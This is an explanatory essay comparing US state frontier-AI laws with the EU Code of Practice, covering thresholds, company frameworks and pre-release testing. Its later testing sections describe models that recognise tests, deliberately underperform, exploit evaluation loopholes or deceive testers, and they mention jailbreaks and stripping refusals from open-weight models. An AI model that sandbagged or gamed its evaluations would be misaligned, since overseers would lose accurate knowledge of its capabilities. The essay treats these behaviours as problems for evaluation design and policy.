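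In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intent to exceed the computation threshold, even if it has not yet done so. A large developer that trains a model in New York or Illinois must have its disclosure statement on file during training as well as at release. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, which would hardly deter a company with $500 million in revenue.

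In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a much stronger duty that would require a developer to have a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

One reason to act this early is that thefts and in-house accidents can happen before release. Stopping is also easier before a company has spent the money and promised the product to customers.

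Before training starts there is no model to test, so the developer can only offer forecasts from smaller models and a description of its security. Requiring a safety case for a run to *continue* partly solves this, because the developer can by then test partly trained versions. A legislature would still have to say how often the run must stop, perhaps at each doubling of computation, and who decides whether the safety case is good enough. If the developer decides, the duty adds paperwork to a judgement it already makes. Giving the decision to a regulator would make the requirement close to a licence to train, and the regulator would need staff able to judge the evidence quickly while very expensive hardware stood idle.

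### Before internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use and the review the company conducts before using a model "extensively" in-house. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

A company does not have to send the summaries before the use begins, so it could run a new model across its whole research staff for most of a quarter before telling the state. The act does not define "extensively", so the company largely decides when the review is due. It can also replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one. New York is a little stricter, because its office has to agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one.

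Illinois requires the same kind of summaries, as the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms.

The EU, by contrast, treats some internal use as equivalent to release. On the European Commission's reading, a developer has placed a model on the market if it uses the model in an internal process that it needs to serve customers or that affects people's rights in the Union. A bank's in-house model for deciding loans would seem to qualify. A model that only helps a laboratory build its next model may not, although that is one of the uses that most worry safety researchers.

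A firm duty to assess a model before extensive internal use looks like the most worthwhile addition to the state laws. At that point the model can be tested, and the company's staff are about to give it access to real systems. The duty would also need to cover the testing itself, because the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 involved an unreleased model and happened during an evaluation. A rule that only required testing before use would not have addressed that risk and would have required the same kind of activity.

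### Before release

The state laws attach most of their duties to "deploying" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. One customer is enough, paying or not. Giving a model to outsiders does not count if the "primary purpose" is to have them develop or evaluate it. Without that exception, a company would have to publish its transparency report before outside testers could contribute to it. A company could abuse the exception by labelling a "preview" for a thousand business customers an evaluation, but the "primary purpose" wording gives an attorney general some basis for objecting.

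The EU's equivalent, as the European Commission explains it, is the first time a developer commercially supplies a model in the Union, whether paid or free. This includes supplying the model as a download or through a chatbot, a mobile app, or an API that other companies' software can use.

Signatories to the EU Code must do more before that point than developers under any of the state laws. Besides writing a framework and reporting to the AI Office, they must fully assess the model's systemic risks and judge the remaining risk acceptable before going ahead. In California, a developer has to assess the model only as its own framework provides.

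The duty is easiest to enforce if it begins at release, because release is public. But commercial pressure is also greatest then, when a company has announced a date and a competitor may be about to launch.

### After substantial modification

Developers keep changing models after release. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version but does not define the term. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. Developers therefore set their own thresholds, and smaller frontier developers, which do not need a framework, do not have to write theirs down. According to the note on Mondaq, Illinois also leaves the term undefined.

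A developer can make a model considerably more dangerous without retraining it, for instance by connecting it to new tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. Such a change probably does not produce a "modified version" of the model. A legislature could address this by listing the changes that require a new review, including new tools and wider access, and letting companies add to the list.

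EU rules depend less on this distinction. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's life. The developer must assess risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It cannot avoid this duty by calling an update minor, though it could still do the assessment badly.

### Open-weight models

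The state laws have no separate rules for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, and the usual thresholds apply.

The EU excuses free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level from some documentation duties. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires licensees to buy a separate licence once they reach a certain number of users.

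The argument for treating open models more lightly is that they help research and competition, and that outsiders can examine them directly. This is convincing for small models but weaker for frontier models, because no one can recall the weights after release, even if an inspection finds a problem. The EU also acknowledges that releasing a model under an open licence may reveal little about its training data.

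Supporters of stricter treatment for models with published weights say the developer has to get everything right before release, because users can strip out the safeguards afterward. Opponents reply that a special burden would fall hardest on the developers who share the most, and that it would not stop a foreign company from posting weights that anyone in California could download.

It is probably better to keep the same thresholds but require the developer of an open-weight model to assess it as though its safeguards had been removed. Developers would have no extra obligations if their model is harmless without safeguards, but would otherwise have to explain why they should publish the weights.

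A foreign developer can shift its EU duties by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. That company would have to meet the provider's duties, even though it may know very little about how the model was trained.

### Models derived from larger ones

Under an EU rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

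The rule spares the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to a model, and the European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it. But it also misses the removal of a model's refusals, the modification that matters most for safety, because this takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to meet the threshold. The Commission might still be able to act against someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals, because the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

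Under the state laws, the modified model may count as a frontier model, since the total computing power includes the original training run. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adjusting a published frontier model is probably not a frontier developer.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A small model trained on a large model's outputs picks up much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original act applied to models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The legislature dropped the provision in the 2026 amendments.

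CSIS thinks lawmakers added the distillation provision because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model. It makes a good argument for dropping the provision, which is that a rule about distillation would not cover small models if developers found another way to make them powerful. But removing the rule left New York with nothing that covers powerful small models, including distilled ones. The state laws appear to count only the computation used to train the small model itself, not the computation used for the large model it was distilled from.

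The EU has more ways to cover distilled models. If a company distils its own model, the result may count as part of the original model's lifecycle, since the Commission gives distillation as an example of why it defines a "model" broadly. If a competitor distils the model by collecting its answers through an API, the Commission can designate the new model once its capabilities match those of frontier models. But the Commission needs evidence of what the small model can do, and for a cheap model from an unfamiliar company, that evidence may not exist until after release.

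## Identifying risks and setting thresholds

The amount of computation used to develop a model determines whether its developer has duties, but is a poor indicator of what harm the model could do. The developer has to assess that itself, usually by listing the possible harms, describing how a model could contribute to each, choosing a measurable sign of danger, and setting the level at which action is needed.

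### From a harm to a threshold

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer that follows the EU Code, applies these steps to cyberattacks. The harm is large-scale damage, for instance to critical infrastructure. The threat model is that AI automates attacks that now take teams of skilled people, making them too frequent for defenders to handle. This becomes likely once a model can carry out attacks for no more than human experts would charge. The measurable sign is the model's success rate on hacking challenges, graded by how long they take a typical expert. The threshold is 50% on eight-hour challenges.

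The level then triggers safeguards. Before building such a model, the developer needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before release, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber functions.

The measure doesn't quite match the threat. It ignores cost, so a model that solved the challenges at twenty times an expert's fee would still cross the threshold. A model that failed the challenges but could run a thousand simpler break-ins at once would not cross it, even though the threat model was largely about frequency. METR presents its threshold as an illustration and warns that the safeguards may be inadequate.

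Most companies have avoided committing to numerical thresholds. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, only xAI's and Magic's relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing. The EU Code requires "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a signatory has to plan for a more dangerous model than its current one. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds.

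Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to choose a measure. Automated research could bring on other dangers much faster, though it is not itself a harm. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, effective computation, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows 9-fold in a normal year. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years.

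Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. It decided that the threshold is not met if automation only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

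### The harms that the laws count

American lawmakers list a few dangers and set a high threshold for the damage. All the US bills that CSIS compared cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes committed with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon listed in the law, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

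These conditions leave out some serious harms. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but probably would not count as a single incident. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the developer could argue that the attack was outside the definition because humans had supervised the model throughout.

The EU's concept of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks and look for others that their model might pose. METR's example suggests selecting the additional risks by criteria such as how far the harm could spread. An earlier draft also included how quickly the harm would develop and whether anyone could repair it, and suggested reviewing the concentration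 of power and risks to economic security.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Large-scale harm, with no fixed number |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level help with making or releasing one | Enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making them easier for more people |
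| Cyberattack | Attacks by the model without meaningful human oversight | Also covers help to human attackers |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer's or user's control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |
| Other risks | Not listed | The developer must look for them |

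### One developer under both laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It has one definition of systemic risk, which covers severe harm, "including" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The definition does not mention serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts, though the word "including" means it could still cover them.

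California's numbers for deaths and property damage are a poor guide to the EU's wider list of risks. A campaign that swung a national election by deceiving voters might kill nobody and damage no property. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but calls its approach "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is plausible because such a campaign's success depends on fake accounts and audiences that a test of the model would not include. But the Code calls for measurable tiers for each risk the developer identifies, and monitoring does not provide them. The fuller framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may include them.

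The EU's list has apparently changed which risks companies document. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in 2025 but included it in the document it wrote for regulators. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a manipulation threshold at Google DeepMind two months after the Code was finished. The threshold applies to models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. The company attributes the addition to its own research, so the timing may be a coincidence.

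Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the very worst outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The company addresses statutory definitions in separate legal documents. For SB 53, it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control.

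Both companies have named a different document from their better-known voluntary policy as their framework under SB 53. California may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk still applies. Anyone judging compliance therefore has to check which document a promise is in.

A developer subject to both regimes would do best to identify risks from the EU's longer list, then check whether each could reach California's minimum. If it started from California's definition, it could easily discard a risk that the EU requires it to assess.

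### Where similar thresholds differ

The table below summarizes the thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. It omits the "tracked" levels that DeepMind added in April 2026, which are for less extreme risks, as Flynn and colleagues explain.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
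| Chemical and biological weapons, lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Gives such people meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Chemical and biological weapons, upper threshold | Lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist in developing and deploying a novel weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, or worse | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel biological one without human intervention | The wording does not single out novel weapons |
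| Cyberattack | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy; tiers in the separate compliance framework | Tier 2 removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks; Tier 3 matches the Critical threshold | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |

Suppose a model could guide a chemistry student through making a known chemical weapon able to kill 60 people. The model would meet OpenAI's lower threshold, which requires only that novices can create a known threat. Sixty deaths would also be enough to meet California's threshold. The model may not meet Anthropic's threshold, which also requires that the student be able to deploy the weapon, and Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" to refer to far worse events.

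Google DeepMind's wording depends on how much harm the help would add, so to apply it to the student, the company would have to estimate how many such people would try and how often they would succeed. It also describes attackers by their resources, while the other two companies describe them by their training, so a rich amateur and a poor expert could count differently under the two approaches.

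The baseline matters just as much. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its upper threshold, against a world with only the best models of 2023. Meta's thresholds, as METR quotes them, depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a free model already gave the same help, a new one would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Meta's. Fixing the baseline to a date keeps the threshold from rising each time a competitor releases a dangerous model.

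OpenAI and Anthropic base their upper biological thresholds on different worst cases. A model that ran laboratory equipment and made a known, regulated pathogen without human intervention would reach OpenAI's top tier but not Anthropic's upper threshold, which is about novel weapons. Anthropic has also changed which actors its upper threshold focuses on. In 2025 it concerned help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. By July 2026 it concerned help to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities that, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.

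For cyberattacks, OpenAI's lower threshold covers a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Anthropic's main policy listed cyber operations among its threats in 2025 but has no cyber threshold now. Yet in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require developers to test for offensive cyber capabilities. It evidently considers the risk important enough to regulate, so its main policy alone gives a misleading picture of what the company tracks.

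Anthropic also has a threshold for sabotage by its own models that depends partly on how people use them. It applies when a model has some ability to act autonomously and deceive, people rely on it heavily, and it has extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

Companies also need a rule for when they cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, as it did with Astra in early August. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence that Astra might meet the threshold as preliminary. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have continued to treat Astra as less dangerous.

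### Limits on capability and limits on risk

All the thresholds so far are mainly capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold limits the probability of a stated harm. For example, it might limit the chance of an attack that kills 50 people to 1 in 10,000 a year. To apply it, the developer has to estimate who would attempt such an attack, how much the model would help them, and how well its safeguards would work.

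Capability thresholds are easier to test against than risk thresholds, but they are a proxy for harm. A model's knowledge of virology, for example, is a concern because someone could use it to cause harm. Risk thresholds address that harm directly and take a developer's safeguards into account, but they require numerical risk estimates that may not exist.

The companies already refer to risk thresholds but do not put numbers on them. Google DeepMind's test refers to "expected harm", which is probability multiplied by severity. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", but an outsider cannot tell from "significantly" whether a doubling of the risk would be too much. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but its section on accepting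 risk sets no numerical limit.

An invented example shows how a numerical limit would work. Suppose that, without AI, 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of mass attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is about 20 × 1/100,000, or 2 in 10,000. A regulator will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from a model. If the model multiplies each group's chance of success by a factor *f*, then:

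added risk per year = 2 × (*f* − 1) in 10,000

A model that multiplies the probability of success by 5 increases it by 8 in 10,000 and fails. If safeguards remove 90% of that increase, 0.8 in 10,000 remains, and the model passes.

| Factor by which the model multiplies success | Safeguards | Added risk per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 8 in 10,000 | Fails |
| 5 | Remove 90% of the addition | 0.8 in 10,000 | Passes |
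| 1.4 | None | 0.8 in 10,000 | Passes |
| 2.6 | None | 3.2 in 10,000 | Fails |

Without safeguards, the verdict depends on whether the model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by more or less than 1.5. A developer might try to estimate this factor by giving volunteers a harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model's help. Suppose 5 of the 50 volunteers without the model succeed. The expected number of successes in the other group would be 7 if the factor were 1.4 and 13 if it were 2.6. Chance alone could easily move each of these counts by two or three, and a task that one person in ten completes is a weak guide to an attack that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. How far tests can establish that a model has crossed a threshold is a question for the testing stage.

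The other inputs are no more certain. If the original chance of success is one in a million, the model with a factor of 5 adds only 0.8 in 10,000 and passes without safeguards. If the model with a factor of 1.4 also encourages ten more groups to try, the yearly risk rises by 2.2 in 10,000 to 4.2 in 10,000, and the model fails. If the safeguards remove 80% of the added risk rather than 90%, the model with a factor of 5 fails. A developer that wanted to pass could therefore do so by choosing favourable assumptions, each of them defensible.

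The choice of baseline matters here too. Suppose a competitor has already released a model with a factor of 5 and no safeguards, which brings the yearly risk to 10 in 10,000. A second model that gives the same help adds almost nothing, so it passes if the regulator compares it with the world as it is, but fails badly if the comparison is with a world without such models. Anthropic calls the first comparison marginal risk analysis. Under its policy, the company can rely on this analysis but will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If a regulator accepted only the marginal comparison, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone else.

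Despite these difficulties, the calculation is useful because it requires a developer to write down its assumptions, so that others can challenge them, and shows which ones determine the result. But the result is too sensitive to those assumptions for a single figure to settle whether a company may release a model.

### Who should set the level

Developers currently set their own thresholds. The argument for this is that they know their models best and can correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. When it dropped fixed tests in 2024, it said they might miss new risks or raise an alarm too early. The company had revised its policy eight times by July 2026, and a statute would have been much harder to change.

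The same company chooses the threshold, tests the model against it and earns money from the release. Engineers at a private company also have no special authority to decide how much risk of mass death the public should bear, because that is not a technical question. Stelling and colleagues gave companies low scores for defining acceptable risk, which suggests that companies have mostly not answered that question.

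Competition strengthens the case for having the state set thresholds. A developer that adopts a strict threshold alone may lose ground to less careful ones without making the world any safer. Anthropic gave this reason in 2026 for turning its full set of safeguards into industry-wide recommendations that it says it cannot promise to follow alone. In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI prefers this honesty to commitments that a company would not keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

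Anthropic itself says that outside bodies should decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. Its June proposal would make developers accountable to a government agency with the power to act on test results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company has used such positions before to set itself apart from competitors that lobby against oversight. This gives Anthropic a commercial motive, but the argument about competition still holds.

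Supporters of state-set limits often point to aviation and nuclear power. American and European guidance for airliners asks manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure will happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. In both industries, public authorities decide how much risk is tolerable, and companies provide evidence that they meet the limit.

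The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is a good guide to who should decide, but a weaker guide to whether the risk can be calculated. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, and engineers have long records of how often parts fail. Severe reactor accidents are rare, but engineers can estimate their likelihood by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted mass attacks. Unlike faulty equipment, attackers also look for ways around safeguards and can switch to a model with weaker protection.

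It would be premature for a legislature to make release depend on a single probability set in law, but a statute could still take some choices away from developers. It could fix the size of the harm, the kind of attacker and the baseline year, so that thresholds at different companies meant the same thing. Developers would then set the capability level and defend it to a public body.

The law could also require a developer to give a range for each uncertain input and act on the worst value in it, much as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra was dangerous. In the invented example, a developer that could only place the factor between 1.4 and 2.6 would have to plan for 2.6. It would need either safeguards that removed about 70% of the added risk or better evidence that the factor was lower.

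## Testing a model before release

A threshold has little effect unless someone tests whether the model has crossed it. The state laws mostly leave the testing method to each developer's framework. The most detailed text in force is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice. Under it, signatories choose tests suited to each risk, elicit the model's full capabilities, check how well the safeguards hold, and bring in outside evaluators. They then give the AI Office the results, with an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

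A signatory must complete the sequence at least once before putting the model on the market. During development, the signatory runs lighter tests, often automated, at points it chooses. METR's example framework schedules these tests at every doubling of effective computation, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or new staff teams get access to it.

### Choosing tests and drawing out ability

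The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers, for instance about virology. It measures what a model knows, which is different from what a person could do with its help. In a task-based test, the model does the work itself, such as breaking into a practice network. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model using any method they can think of. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. Tests that come closer to the actual harm tend to cost more and take longer.

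The Code requires tests to be valid and reproducible but does not prescribe a test for each risk. Tests must measure what they claim to measure, give results that hold outside the test setting, and be repeatable by others. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks covers only the dangers its designers thought of. A legislature could usefully require developers to write down, before testing, which result would count as crossing the threshold, so that they cannot decide what a score means after seeing it.

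The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Engineers call this elicitation: giving the model tools, more time to reason, better instructions, repeated attempts or some extra training, to see what it can do at its best. METR's illustrative threshold for cyberattacks was a 50% success rate on challenges that take an expert eight hours. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each such challenge on a single attempt, which is well below the threshold. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a given challenge at least once in five tries is

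1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The same model is therefore below or above the threshold depending on whether success is measured on one try or the best of five. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, so the best of five is often the more relevant figure. Developers have begun to report best-of-five results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' reporting with the Code, lists success within five attempts among the published results of weapons-related tests.

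Under the Code, testers must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and give it the tools it will have in the finished product. A developer that plans to let customers connect the model to a web browser, for example, must test it with one. Predicting what misusers could manage is harder, because after release a great many people will look for tricks that a small team missed. The Code therefore requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the chance that tests understated the model's ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been.

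### With and without safeguards

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score zero on a weapons test because it lacks the ability or because it refused, and the score alone doesn't show which. The Code therefore says that testers should have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, often called "helpful-only".

Suppose that version gives correct guidance in 30 of 50 trials. With its safeguards on, the model gives none when testers ask plainly, but gives it in 4 of 50 trials when they use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The first result shows the model's capability, and so which capability threshold it has reached. The jailbreak result is the best available guide to what a determined misuser would get from the released product. If the developer reported only that the model gave no guidance when asked plainly, the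 report would be true but would omit both results that matter.

A signatory must give the AI Office a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out. The Code also requires more testing of safeguards the more the developer relies on them. A model too weak to help anyone cause harm needs little such testing. If the argument for release depends on a single filter, testers have to attack that filter thoroughly. For a model with published weights, they would also have to retrain it to see how easily its refusals can be removed.

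### What a run of failures proves

If testers give a model 60 independent attempts at one step in making a weapon and it fails every time, they can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. After *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

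| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 5% success rate is high for anything an attacker can easily repeat. At 4.9% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would give an attacker a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The same rate matters less for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks and uses up scarce materials, so the number of attempts testers should have to make depends on the threat.

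The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the real task. Testers who make 60 attempts, ten at each of six tasks, learn a lot about those tasks but not much about a seventh. The bound applies only to the model version, tools and time limit that the testers used. But a single success proves that the model can sometimes do the task, unless it cheated.

Developers should therefore not be able to report such a result simply as "no evidence of dangerous capability". The Code helps prevent this by requiring signatories to give the AI Office all the results relevant to understanding the risk, explain how they ran and scored each test, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. A legislature could also require developers to report the number of independent attempts and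 the upper bound, which would add almost no work for them.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A randomized uplift study gives the most direct evidence of whether a model helps people do dangerous biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet but no AI, or the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

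The participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which protocols or materials to use. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

Nine completions are too few to support a firm conclusion, even though the result looks reassuring. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the standard formula for sample sizes, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% (with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level).

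Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a post hoc analysis, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from somewhat less successful to more than twice as successful.

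The invented risk limit from earlier let a model pass without safeguards if it multiplied an attacker's chance of success by less than 1.5. The models would pass on the trial's central estimate but fail by a wide margin at the top of the interval. Even this comparison overstates what the trial can show, because helping with a typical laboratory task is different from helping with an attack.

It is also unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so people with more practice might gain more. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial can't show whether AI would help with those steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst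 case.

The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and took more than 22,000 hours of participants' paid time. Two newer models became available to the AI group during the trial, one of them four days before the last session on 22 August 2025. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, by which time developers had moved on to other models.

A law requiring a trial like this before every release would delay each model by months, and the results would often be ambiguous. Such trials are more useful for checking the cheaper tests. The models in this trial performed very well on written biology tests but gave novices little measurable help in the lab, which suggests that written tests overstate the danger from novices. A regulator could pay for a larger trial every year or two and use it to interpret the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. In the meantime, developers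 have to act on uncertain results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

Running more attempts or recruiting more participants reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

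The two problems distort results in different directions. A model that exploits a loophole, such as by finding the answer file instead of solving the problem, gets a score that is too high. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly (sandbagging) or behave well only during the test. The 5% bound after 60 failures holds only if the model was trying. If it was not, even 6,000 failures would be no better evidence. Tests of what a model *tends* to do are especially vulnerable to models recognising them, because behaving well in a test doesn't reduce a model's ability to behave badly later.

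The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, but no known method reliably rules out such deception. Testers can make the test environment resemble ordinary use, train the model further on the task to see whether hidden ability appears, and read its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. They can also read the records of individual runs, not just the final score. These methods take time and deep access to the model, so a requirement that gives testers a few days with a public version won't catch much sandbagging.

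Tests can also become too easy. Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench showed that the model was at least as capable as the benchmark could measure, and OpenAI had to build a harder test to learn more. METR has had the same difficulty measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the May 2026 update to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that the current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

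When a model scores close to the maximum on a test, the result can show that the model has crossed a low threshold but not that it is below a higher one, which is usually what a developer needs to show before release. Harder tests are slow to build, partly because someone has to measure how long people take to do the tasks. Timing five experts on a single 40-hour task uses 200 hours of expert work, and a useful test needs many tasks. A statute that named a particular benchmark would therefore soon be out of date. The Code's phrase "state-of-the-art" avoids that problem but leaves developers less certain about what will satisfy the regulator. A sensible compromise would be to require a harder test whenever a model scores close to the maximum on the existing one, and to treat the higher threshold as possibly crossed until the developer has run it.

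### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff can start testing before the model is finished. Their employer wants to sell it, so the Code is meant to ensure at least that they are competent and well equipped. It suggests qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field, and requires enough computing power for long and repeated runs. It also calls for engineers who can spot the software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. For most risks, it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for testing.

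Outside evaluators that the developer brings in are entitled to adequate access, information and time on the same terms. Depending on the test, this can include the helpful-only version of the model, its chain of thought and its internal calculations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. These provisions address the limited access, information and time that outside evaluators have typically had. But the text leaves the parties to interpret "adequate" and "appropriate", and an evaluator that hopes to work with the developer again may not want to argue about what they mean.

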